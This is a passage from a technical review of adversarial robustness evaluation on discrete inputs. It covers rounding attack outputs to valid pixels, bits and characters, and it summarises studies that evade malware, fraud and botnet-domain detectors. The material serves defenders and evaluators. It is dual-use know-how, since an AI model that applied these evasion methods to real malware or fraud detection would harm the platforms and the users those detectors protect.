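| Feature | Valid values | Smallest valid change after rescaling | Largest valid change with a budget of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 0 to 255 | 0.004 | 76 grey levels |
| Age | 17 to 90 | 0.014 | 21 years |
| Number of open loans | 0 to 5 | 0.2 | one loan |
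| App permission | 0 or 1 | 1 | none |
| Marital status, one-hot | a single 1 | 1 in each of two columns | none |

In a one-hot encoding, each category has its own column. Changing the category switches one column off and another on, so it counts as two changed features under L0 and has an L2 norm of √2, about 1.4. A budget of 0.3 rules out every change of category or permission, as it does for the flags in network traffic.

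Numbering the categories creates a different problem. If single is 0, divorced is 1 and married is 2, an attack that moves a person from single towards married passes through divorced. If the attack stops at 1.2, rounding to the nearest whole number gives divorced only because divorced was numbered 1.

### Three ways to round a bit

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, attacked eight Android malware detectors. Each detector uses 10,000 yes/no features of an app, such as whether it requests a particular permission or calls a particular function. The attacks changed the feature vectors, not the apps, so an attack succeeded if the detector classified the changed vector as harmless. The results do not show that a working malicious app could produce such a vector.

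Ordinary gradient attacks return fractions, such as 0.57 for a feature that was 0. The researchers compared three ways to turn the fractions into bits:

- Threshold rounding turns values of 0.5 or more into 1 and the rest into 0.
- Randomised rounding turns 0.57 into 1 with a probability of 57%.
- Prioritised rounding returns to the original vector and sorts the features by how far the attack moved them. Starting with the largest move, it flips one feature at a time and runs the detector after each flip. It stops when the detector classes the vector as harmless.

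Suppose a linear detector flags an app if its score is at least zero. The score starts at 0.7, and adding four features would lower it by 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The smallest L2 change that brings the score to zero raises these features by about 0.57, 0.47, 0.28 and 0.19. Threshold rounding adds only the first feature, which leaves a score of 0.1, so the attack fails. Randomised rounding succeeds about 45% of the time. Prioritised rounding adds the first feature and checks the detector's output. The app is still flagged, so it adds the second feature, which lowers the score to −0.4, and the attack succeeds.

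Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested the rules on the Carlini–Wagner attack and on σ-zero, which tries to change as few features as possible. These are the success rates with no limit on the number of changed features, where "next best" is the better of threshold and randomised rounding:

| Detector | Carlini–Wagner, next best | Carlini–Wagner, prioritised | σ-zero, next best | σ-zero, prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
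| Undefended network | 49.5% | 100% | 94.9% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 26.1% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 86.0% |
| AT-MaxMA | 37.2% | 65.4% | 81.3% | 92.6% |
| PAD-SMA | 8.3% | 36.8% | 69.9% | 79.6% |

AT-rFGSM is a network adversarially trained against repeated FGSM, and AT-MaxMA is one trained against a mixture of attacks. PAD-SMA adds a second network to detect attacks.

As with images, the choice of rounding rule matters most for the Carlini–Wagner attack. σ-zero makes fewer, larger changes, so a larger share of them survives rounding under any rule.

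Part of the gain from prioritised rounding may come from testing more inputs, because it runs the detector after every flip, while threshold rounding produces a single vector. The paper's description also mentions the importance of each feature, but the published algorithm sorts only by the size of the move. The loss-aware rounding for images does weigh the effect of each step on the model.

### An attack that counts its changes

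Even with prioritised rounding, the Carlini–Wagner attack failed on 63% of apps against PAD-SMA. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi therefore designed σ-binary, an attack that already favours a few large changes while it searches over real numbers. The natural measure for bits is the Hamming distance, which equals the L0 norm of the change. It has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth version,

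$$\tilde d_H=\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to feature $i$ and $\sigma$ is a small positive constant. Each term is close to 0 when the change is much smaller than $\sqrt{\sigma}$ and close to 1 when it is much larger. With $\sigma=0.01$, for example, one change of 1 adds 0.99 to the sum, while a hundred changes of 0.1 add 50. The L2 norm is 1 in both cases, so an L2 attack has no reason to prefer the single change, which is the only one that survives threshold rounding.

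σ-binary minimises the detector's loss for the label "harmless" plus this distance divided by the number of features. It also resets the smallest changes to zero as it goes. At every iteration it applies prioritised rounding to the current result and saves the best valid vector so far. When the search settles, the attack shifts its target back and forth across the decision boundary, which gives the rounding more candidates to work with.

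Against PAD-SMA, σ-binary succeeded on 94.6% of apps. An evaluator who had run only the Carlini–Wagner attack with the next-best rounding would have measured 8.3% success and overestimated robustness by at least 86 percentage points.

### PAD-SMA with small and unlimited budgets

PAD-SMA trains both of its networks against a mixture of attacks. In its developers' tests, none of 15 gradient attacks succeeded more than 17% of the time, even with no limit on how many features they could change.

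σ-binary accounts for only part of the difference between that figure and 94.6%. An L2 version of PGD also succeeded on 79.9% of apps when Jafari and Shameli-Sendi gave it 10,000 iterations, tuned its settings to the detector and applied prioritised rounding. Targeting the whole system mattered too. When σ-binary ignored the second network, only 3.3% of its attacks got through.

The results depend heavily on how many features the attacker may change:

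| Detector | Success with at most 10 changes | With at most 50 | No limit | Harmless apps flagged without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 9.6% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 10.4% |

The figures without a limit are of little use for judging the detectors. An attacker who may change any feature can evade detection by copying the entire vector of a harmless app that the detector accepts. PAD-SMA accepts about 90% of harmless apps, so there is always a vector to copy and the true robust accuracy is zero. The missing 5.4% is therefore due to a weakness of the attack. The copied vector would also probably describe an app that no longer does anything malicious.

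An attack that changes at most 10 of 10,000 features leaves most of the app's original description intact, so its success is more informative about the detector. The limit also affects the ranking, since PAD-SMA does best without one but AT-MaxMA is clearly more robust at 10 and 50 changes.

Ten changes can still be easy or impossible to make in a real app, depending on which features change. Requesting an unused permission may take one line, while removing a function call could disable the malware. *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) describes a malware detection contest in which each Windows program has 22,761 yes/no features that record which system functions it can call. The organisers allowed changes only from 0 to 1, because adding a call should leave the program working, but removing one might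 not.

This add-only rule can stop an attack that rounding would have left intact, because the attacker cannot remove a call even when the gradient favours it and the change is already a whole step. Even so, additions alone reduced the detection rate of undefended networks to single figures. The winning attack used the gradient to choose several bits to flip at once, then checked the real loss. Verwer and colleagues report that this kind of search beat purely gradient-based methods.

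### Adding records to a shopping history

Some sellers on the Chinese shopping site TaoBao pay for fake purchases to make their goods look popular. In *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform*, Guo, Li and colleagues attacked the site's own fraud detector in 2019. The detector uses counts of a buyer's interactions with each category of goods in the past month, such as adding items to the shopping cart. A fraudster can add these interactions with a script, so the attacks were only allowed to increase the counts.

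The choice of norm affects which changes the budget allows. An L0 budget would let the fraudster add any number of records in one category. An L-infinity budget of 1 would allow a new record in every category, a pattern unlike any real shopper's. Guo and colleagues therefore mainly used the L2 norm and the L1 norm, which here is the total number of added records.

The detector rescales each count $x$ to $\log(x+1)/\log M$, where $M$ is the largest count in the training data. If $M$ is 1,000, the first record in a category raises the scaled value by 0.10, while the 101st raises it by 0.0014. If the budget were set on the scaled values, the first record would use about 70 times as much of it as the 101st, even though the fraudster's script does the same work to add each one. Guo and colleagues avoid this by setting the budget in records.

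The R3 attack first solves the problem over real numbers, writing the changes in a form that cannot exceed the budget, so the optimiser needs no separate correction. It then rounds up every change whose fractional part exceeds a threshold chosen to fit the budget. For example, with a budget of three records, the real-valued solution might add 0.9, 0.7, 0.45, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25 records in six categories. A threshold of 0.5 would add only two records, but a threshold of 0.42 would add all three.

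Guo and colleagues compared R3 with a search that never leaves the grid. It adds or removes one record at a time, or moves a record from one category to another. They measured average precision, which summarises how well the detector finds fraud without flagging honest buyers. Lower values mean a stronger attack:

| Attack | 10 added records | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
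| All changes from one gradient | 0.817 | 0.798 | 0.787 |
| Carlini–Wagner, rounded | 0.763 | 0.516 | 0.442 |
| R3 | 0.745 | 0.463 | 0.251 |
| Search on the grid | 0.726 | 0.434 | 0.238 |

Rounding probably does not explain why R3 beat the Carlini–Wagner attack, because Guo and colleagues rounded both in a similar way. The attacks do differ in how they handle the budget. R3 builds the limit into its variables, while the Carlini–Wagner attack penalizes large changes and has to search for the right penalty weight.

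The small gap between R3 and the grid search suggests that rounding weakened R3 only slightly here. It weakened R3 more under a tight L2 budget, because each rounding decision matters more when only a few records can change. With a budget of 4, which allows at most 16 new records, average precision was 0.68 under R3 and 0.57 under the grid search. With a budget of 6, the two attacks were equally strong.

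About two thirds of the fraudulent transactions came from buyers with no recorded interactions. With 30 added records, the grid search got 97.8% of these transactions past the detector, compared with 66.4% of the others. This may be partly because, on the logarithmic scale, the first records added to an empty history change the detector's input most. Adversarial training largely solved the problem for the attacks in the study, keeping average precision at 0.859 or above even with 50 added records.

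### When columns have to agree

Tables of customer, medical or network data often mix counts, categories and measurements, and the columns have to be consistent with each other. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) handles four kinds of rule. Some features cannot change, others have upper and lower limits, each has a type (continuous, whole-number or category), and some must satisfy a relation with other features. In the paper's credit data, for instance, a loan runs for either 36 or 60 months, and a customer cannot have more open accounts than total accounts.

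Their gradient attack, CAPGD, turns the relations into penalties. For these two rules, the penalty is

$$\min(|t-36|,\,|t-60|)+\max(0,\,a_{\text{open}}-a_{\text{total}}),$$

where $t$ is the term in months and the two $a$'s are the numbers of accounts. It is zero only when the application obeys both rules. CAPGD subtracts the penalty from the loss it tries to raise, follows the gradient, and halves its step size when progress stalls. After each move it runs a repair step that keeps the types and limits valid. If a rule says that one feature must equal a formula, the repair step also recalculates that feature.

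The penalty can trap a gradient attack at a term of 36 months, because the penalty rises until the term reaches 48 months, even though 60 would be valid. CAA, the full attack, therefore runs CAPGD first and then tries a slower genetic search called MOEVA on the inputs where CAPGD failed. An output counts as a success only if the model misclassifies it, it satisfies every rule and it stays within the budget. Simonetto and colleagues count invalid outputs as correct classifications.

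They tested five kinds of neural network on four datasets with an L2 budget of 0.5. On phishing addresses, CAPGD cut one network's accuracy from 93.6% to 10.9%, while an earlier attack of the same kind left it at 91.9%. On the credit data, it cut another network's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%. CAA was at least as strong as every other attack in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset, and up to five times faster than MOEVA alone. In the other, a version of Kulynych and colleagues' graph search did slightly better. If the features run from 0 to 1, however, a budget of 0.5 rules out any change of category, so these successes probably came from numerical features.

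Rounding an attack's output can fail to fix a broken rule between features, and it can also break a rule that the real-valued output obeyed. Suppose an attack returns 13.4 open accounts and 12 accounts in total. Open accounts cannot exceed the total, so both 13 and 14 are invalid unless another feature also changes. If two packet counts must add up to a total, an attack could return valid sums such as 3.4 + 2.4 = 5.8, but rounding each number to the nearest integer gives counts of 3 and 2 and a total of 6.

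The fourth dataset, which records botnet traffic, has 360 relations between features. These are the accuracies on it:

| Network | No attack | CAPGD | CAA with 100 search iterations | CAA with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

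CAPGD failed, but the search showed that almost all the robustness of RLN, VIME and TabNet was only apparent. For TabTransformer and STG, either the rules allow hardly any harmful inputs or the search missed them.

Simonetto and colleagues reran CAPGD enforcing only some of the relations. With just the 34 rules that limit packets to 1,500 bytes, VIME's accuracy fell to 0% and TabNet's to 31%. With just one rule, which requires two sums over a total of 90 features to be equal, CAPGD again had no effect. The repair step probably cannot help there, because it handles an equality only when one side is a single feature. All these rules concern relations between features, so the tests suggest that the relations, not rounding, blocked the attack.

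### A benchmark without a rounding step

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares five gradient attacks on four models and 11 tabular datasets, three of which include category features. One-hot coding turns the eight category features in the Adult census data into 99 of its 105 columns. The researchers rescale all numerical features to between 0 and 1.

On the neural networks for the Adult data and for COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records, four of the five attacks changed at most 1% of the category columns but between 72% and 99% of the numerical ones. PGD, the exception, changed about half of the category columns. He et al. suggest that its projection step helps it move between categories. PGD's random starting point is a simpler explanation. In a column that holds 0, half of all random moves go below 0, and an attack that keeps values between 0 and 1 resets these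 to 0. About half of the columns then differ from the original, whether or not the changes help to fool the model.

The benchmark does not describe a step that converts the results back to valid categories or whole numbers, so a successful attack may produce a record with an age of 38.4 and a value of 0.2 for "divorced". At the benchmark's standard L-infinity budget of 0.3, choosing the category with the largest value would restore every original category. However, some of the attacks may have had a larger budget, because the average L2 distance for PGD on one Adult model was 4.42, and a budget of 0.3 on 105 columns allows at most about 3.1. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing attacks over real numbers, but they do not measure how many valid records fool the models.

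He et al. conclude that one-hot coding and the usual norms may suit such data poorly. They suggest alternatives such as Gower's distance, which can combine numerical differences with a same-or-different comparison for categories.

### From vectors back to letters

Characters have no numerical order to round along either. Computers infected with botnet malware often find their controller by trying long lists of generated domain names, and security teams train classifiers to recognise such names. Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024), in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, attacked one of these classifiers, whose first layer replaces each character with a vector called an embedding. Gradient attacks can change the vectors, but the changed vectors almost never match any character exactly, and the botnet's operators have to register a name made of real characters.

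Drichel and colleagues replace each vector with that of the nearest character. Suppose an attack moves the vector for "k" 40% of the way to the vector for "e". The nearest character is still "k" unless a third one lies closer, so the name may not change. If the attack moves the vector 60% of the way, the character may become "e", and the replacement then moves the vector the remaining 40%. An attack that fools the classifier with the altered vectors therefore works only if the finished name also fools it.

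The nearest character depends on how the attacker measures distance. Drichel and colleagues tried the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the vectors. Their attack also had to produce valid domain names. For example, a name cannot begin or end with a hyphen, so at those positions the attack uses the nearest character other than a hyphen.

An attack must also set the length of the name. The classifier fills unused positions with a padding character, and an attack may produce one in the middle of a name. One method ends the name at the first padding character, but keeps at least seven characters because shorter names are more likely to be taken. This discards any useful changes after the cut. The other method tries every length from 7 to 63 and keeps the name with the highest loss. Its loss is never lower than the first method's, because it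 also tries the length that the first method would choose.

Three distances and two ways to set the length give six mappings. Drichel and colleagues combined these with five gradient attacks and added two attacks that swap characters directly, for a total of 32 attacks. Classifiers without special training missed nearly 100% of the malicious names under 19 of them. The researchers set no limit on how much a name could change, because users rarely see the names that malware looks up.

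An attacker who could submit any vector would be stronger than one who has to submit a name, but training only against vectors may waste some of the model's capacity on inputs that no name can produce. Drichel and colleagues therefore propose alternating between the two kinds of attack during adversarial training, and report that this made the classifier significantly more robust.

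## How can an evaluator tell real robustness from a failed attack?

Drichel and colleagues judged each attack by the finished domain name. Any test on a grid of allowed inputs needs to do the same, counting an attack as successful only if the final, valid input fools the complete model. If an attack fails by this rule, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. To help tell which, an evaluator can define the test precisely, attack in several ways and compare the results with a proof of robustness.

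### Defining the test

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends starting with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. For discrete inputs, the description of capabilities should include the valid values of each feature, the step size, and where the rounding happens. If the model rounds its own input, the rounding is part of the model under test.

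The budget should be in steps. The competition that *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes did this by setting an L-infinity limit of between 4 and 16 whole pixel values. A decimal budget is ambiguous because image software rescales pixels in different ways. Bu and colleagues list three common conversions of a pixel value $i$, and a budget of 8/255 on the rescaled values means something different in each:

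| Rescaled value | Size of one step | A budget of 8/255, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| $i/255 - 0.5$ | 1/255 | 8 |
| $2i/255 - 1$ | 2/255 | 4 |
| $i$ minus the average pixel value | 1 | 0.03 |

In the last row, the original is the only valid image within the budget, so the model would keep its full accuracy. That result would be correct but uninformative.

### Running the attacks and counting successes

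After each attack, the evaluator converts the output to a valid input, remeasures its distance from the original, and runs the complete model on it. The evaluator should report the success rate before and after conversion, as Bu and colleagues do, and name the rounding rule. A large drop in the success rate after rounding is a reason to try a better attack.

The next attack should be designed for the grid, for example by choosing each rounding direction by its effect on the loss, or by searching in whole grid steps. If the model does the rounding, the attack must also get around the zero gradient. In *Dithering Defense*, accuracy under PGD was 80.1% with plain rounding to three levels and 87.8% with dithering. Such figures are close to the true robustness only if the attack has useful gradients through the rounding. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against attacks that ignore the defence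 "of very limited utility".

Another suggested check is to double the number of iterations and see whether the attack succeeds more often. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on common image datasets, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, while gradient-free attacks can need over 100,000 queries.

The evaluator should then combine the attacks input by input. If $c_a(i)$ is 1 when the model is still right on input $i$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, the measured robustness is

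$$M=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a c_a(i).$$

Suppose one attack succeeds on inputs 1 to 30 out of 100 and another succeeds on inputs 21 to 50. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 70%, but together they leave 50%.

### Warning signs and their harmless causes

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger perturbation budget doesn't increase the success rate, or an unlimited budget doesn't bring 100% success. On a grid, all of these signs can also have other causes.

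Increasing the budget in small increments shows whether accuracy changes where it should. The right pattern depends on who rounds and where the clean values lie. For L-infinity budgets, in steps of the relevant grid, the true robust accuracy behaves as follows:

| Budget | Format requires whole steps | Model rounds, clean values on its levels | Model rounds, clean values between its levels |
|---|---|---|---|
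| below 0.5 | flat | flat | can fall anywhere |
| 0.5 to 1 | flat | can drop at 0.5, then flat | can fall anywhere |
| 1 to 1.5 | can drop at 1, then flat | flat | can fall anywhere |

A flat curve below half a step is therefore expected in the first two cases. It is suspicious when a model rounds photographs to a few levels, because some pixels start close enough to a threshold for a small change to push them across. If the format requires whole steps and accuracy drops at half a step, the attack's changes were probably rounded up and exceeded the budget.

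Accuracy may also rise at a larger budget because the attack searched less well there. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), which tests versions of a quantum machine-learning model, ran PGD separately at each budget. In 5 of 40 distinct cases, the loss did not rise steadily with the budget. The paper corrects for this by carrying the best result from each smaller budget over to the larger ones, which is valid because the larger budgets also allow every change the smaller one does. After this correction, the loss can never fall as the budget grows, so the lack of a drop is not evidence that the attack worked well. The paper rightly keeps the uncorrected results too.

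A single-step attack such as FGSM can do better than an iterative one after rounding even if the gradients are fine, because its changes often survive rounding better than those of an attack that stops at the decision boundary. If the iterative attack does better before rounding but worse afterwards, the problem is the final rounding rather than the gradient.

The same check helps when a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack, since a search in whole-number steps loses nothing to rounding. If the gradient-free attack does no better, that is only weak evidence of robustness, because a flat output can stop both a gradient attack and a gradient-free attack that estimates slopes, such as ZOO.

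If the model does its own rounding, the evaluator can switch it off during the attack and restore it for the final test. This broke one version of Sabre. If the attack fools the unrounded model but not the complete one, the rounding may block harmful changes, or the attack may have stopped just short of a rounding threshold. If the attack can't fool even an undefended network without rounding, the attack is probably faulty.

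An evaluator can check an attack by trying random admissible changes, and Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 per input. In the linear example with 100 features, randomly moving every feature up or down by one step fools the model about once in 1,100 tries, whereas FGSM succeeds on its first try. If 100,000 random draws find nothing, the evaluator can be 95% confident that less than 0.003% of the admissible inputs fool the model. But for one-step changes to a small colour image, 0.003% of the admissible inputs is still a number with more than 1,460 digits. On a small grid, random draws can beat a gradient attack because they cover most of the inputs. The gradient attack is still inadequate in that case, but its gradients need not be misleading.

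Finally, the evaluator can raise the budget until the model has to fail. An L-infinity budget of half the pixel range can turn any image uniformly grey, so no model can do better than guessing, as Carlini and colleagues point out. On the 8-bit grid this takes a budget of 128 levels, because 127 leaves black and white pixels one level apart. Sabre's accuracy of about 93% at this budget was a clear warning that the attack was failing.

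This check assumes that the attacker can reach inputs that the model must get wrong. With yes/no features, a budget of 0.5 allows no valid change, so full accuracy is the correct result. Rules about which features can change may also keep accuracy above zero at any budget, as in the complete search of the Twitter detector.

### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead give the attack a problem with a known solution. For each test image, they:

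1. keep the whole network except its last layer;
2. draw random images well inside the budget, and at least one at its edge;
3. train a new last layer to separate the edge images from the original and the inner ones;
4. run the evaluation's own attack on this modified network.

The edge images now fool the network by design, so an attack that finds nothing is too weak. To pass, an attack has to succeed on at least 95% of the test images and do much better than random guesses.

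Of 13 published evaluations that had overestimated robustness, 11 failed the test, including the one for thermometer encoding. In another evaluation, the attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to a setting that let the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they corrected the setting and raised the number of iterations from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example. The corrected attack also reduced the real defence's accuracy from 60% to at most 1%.

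A flawed attack can still pass the test. One passed even though it pushed inputs away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted problem can also be too easy. For one defence, random guesses solved it more than 75% of the time.

To use this test on a grid, the evaluator should plant only inputs that lie on the grid, because an attack restricted to the grid cannot find any others. If the model rounds away every change within the budget, its last layer receives the same input for the edge images as for the original, and no training can separate them. Zimmermann and colleagues skip images that they cannot separate, but when the budget is below half a rounding step, that failure is a sign of real protection.

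### When a standard suite fails

AutoAttack is a popular suite that combines several gradient attacks with Square Attack and needs no tuning. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports that AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy in all but one case, often by over 10 percentage points. These results make AutoAttack a useful baseline.

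Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, show how badly it can fail. They placed a denoising network in front of an adversarially trained classifier and trained only the new part, very slowly, for at most one pass through the data. They also tested a system that picks one of three such models at random for each query. These are the accuracies on 500 CIFAR-10 images with an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

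| Attack | Single model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, plus Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Adaptive attack | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The denoising network hardly changes an image, so for the adaptive attack, Boytsov and colleagues made adversarial images for the classifier alone and then submitted them to the complete system.

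They conclude that the denoising network masked the gradients. For the single model, the large drop in accuracy under Square Attack was a clear warning. On networks with ordinary adversarial training, they had found the opposite order. PGD left one network at 42% accuracy, while a version that estimated the gradients left it at 53%. Choosing models at random hid this warning, probably because a change in the loss could come from either Square Attack's own move or a switch to a different model. Another sign of masking was that similar models kept some accuracy even when the attacker could change every pixel across its full range.

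The result shows that an evaluator can run a respected suite and still overestimate robust accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. It doesn't measure how much protection rounding gives, because these models don't round their input.

### Bounding the true value

As Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, explain, formal guarantees give a lower bound on robustness and attacks give an upper bound. In an invented example, a model classifies all 1,000 test images correctly before any attack, and the file format requires whole-number pixels. The evaluator gets these results:

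| Test | Images still correct or proved safe | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, before rounding | 45% | at most 45% withstand every real-valued change |
| Standard attack, rounded to the nearest value | 90% | at most 90% withstand every valid change |
| Attack adapted to the grid | 55% | at most 55% withstand every valid change |
| Certificate for all real-valued changes | 40% | at least 40% withstand both |

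The standard attack succeeded on 55% of images before rounding and 10% afterwards, a relative drop (the rounding gap) of 82%. Measured robust accuracy after rounding was therefore 90%. The true robust accuracy on the integer grid is between 40% and 55%, so at least 35 percentage points of the measured 90% were only apparent robustness.

The other 15 points are unknown, and may include images that are safe only because of the grid, images that are safe from all changes but that the certificate could not prove safe, and images for which the attack missed a harmful change. The evaluator cannot yet conclude that the grid provides any real protection, because the same 40% to 45% of images could be robust with or without it.

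More work should go into the 150 undecided images. Suppose an exact search of their valid changes proves 60 of them safe, finds adversarial examples for 50, and runs out of time on 40. The share of all images that withstand every valid change is then between 46% and 50%. At most 45% withstand every real-valued change, so the grid accounts for at least one percentage point of the robustness.

These bounds apply to the 1,000 test images. For new images of the same kind, sampling adds about three percentage points of uncertainty to each bound.

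Both bounds must refer to the same model, inputs and budget. If an attack fools the model on an image that the certificate covers, something is wrong. Jung and Szyller (2026) note in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample refutes a certificate, whereas a measured accuracy allows for some failures. On a grid, the evaluator should first check whether rounding pushed the attack over its budget. The certificate may also be wrong. Talluri reports that a recent benchmark revealed bugs in three established verification tools.

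An average can also hide how easily the weakest inputs fail. Jung and Szyller gave wrong labels to 1% of an adversarially trained network's training images, choosing images near the decision boundary. Small changes restored the true label for 91% of the images the network had learned to mislabel, while attacks on ordinary images succeeded 37% of the time. The comparison is uneven, because pushing an image back towards its true label is probably easier than pushing it towards a wrong one. Still, reporting the smallest successful change for each input would show weaknesses that a single accuracy figure leaves out.

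### Should the test allow inputs off the grid?

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on the 2017 contest, describes a scenario in which the attacker can choose the exact floating-point values that enter the model. Bonnet and colleagues quote the report's justification that an attacker might upload an image file that the service's software misreads. They reply that such a file exploits the image-loading software, not the classifier, and that ordinary software security should deal with it. They add that checking for off-grid inputs would be the simplest defence and would block most attacks in the literature.

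The main argument for allowing off-grid inputs is caution, since a model that withstands every real-valued change also withstands every valid one. Carlini and colleagues add that a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Their claim is often true of image classifiers when the budget is several steps, but it can be false when the budget is close to a single step, as in the linear example with an L2 budget just over 3.

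The caution also depends on having a proof. In the invented example, the real-valued attack left 45% of images correct, but true accuracy on the grid could be as low as 40%, because that attack may have missed harmful images too. The attack's score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness to valid inputs.

For tabular data, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) requires the changed features to obey known rules but does not require the evaluator to build the real object they describe, such as a working program, which takes far more effort. Unrealistic examples may also be useful in training. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi et al., 2022) studied this for text, botnet detection and malware detection, and looked for patterns that distinguish the helpful unrealistic examples from the rest.

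Carlini and colleagues' distinction between research goals resolves much of the dispute. Researchers studying a network's worst-case behavior can use any inputs they define clearly, but a security test should model an attacker who could exist. An attacker targeting a service that reads only image files must submit whole-number pixel values. Some other systems do let attackers submit fractional values, such as an interface that accepts decimals. Bu and colleagues also exempt printed images from the rounding problem, since the attacker changes a physical object and a camera produces the pixel values.
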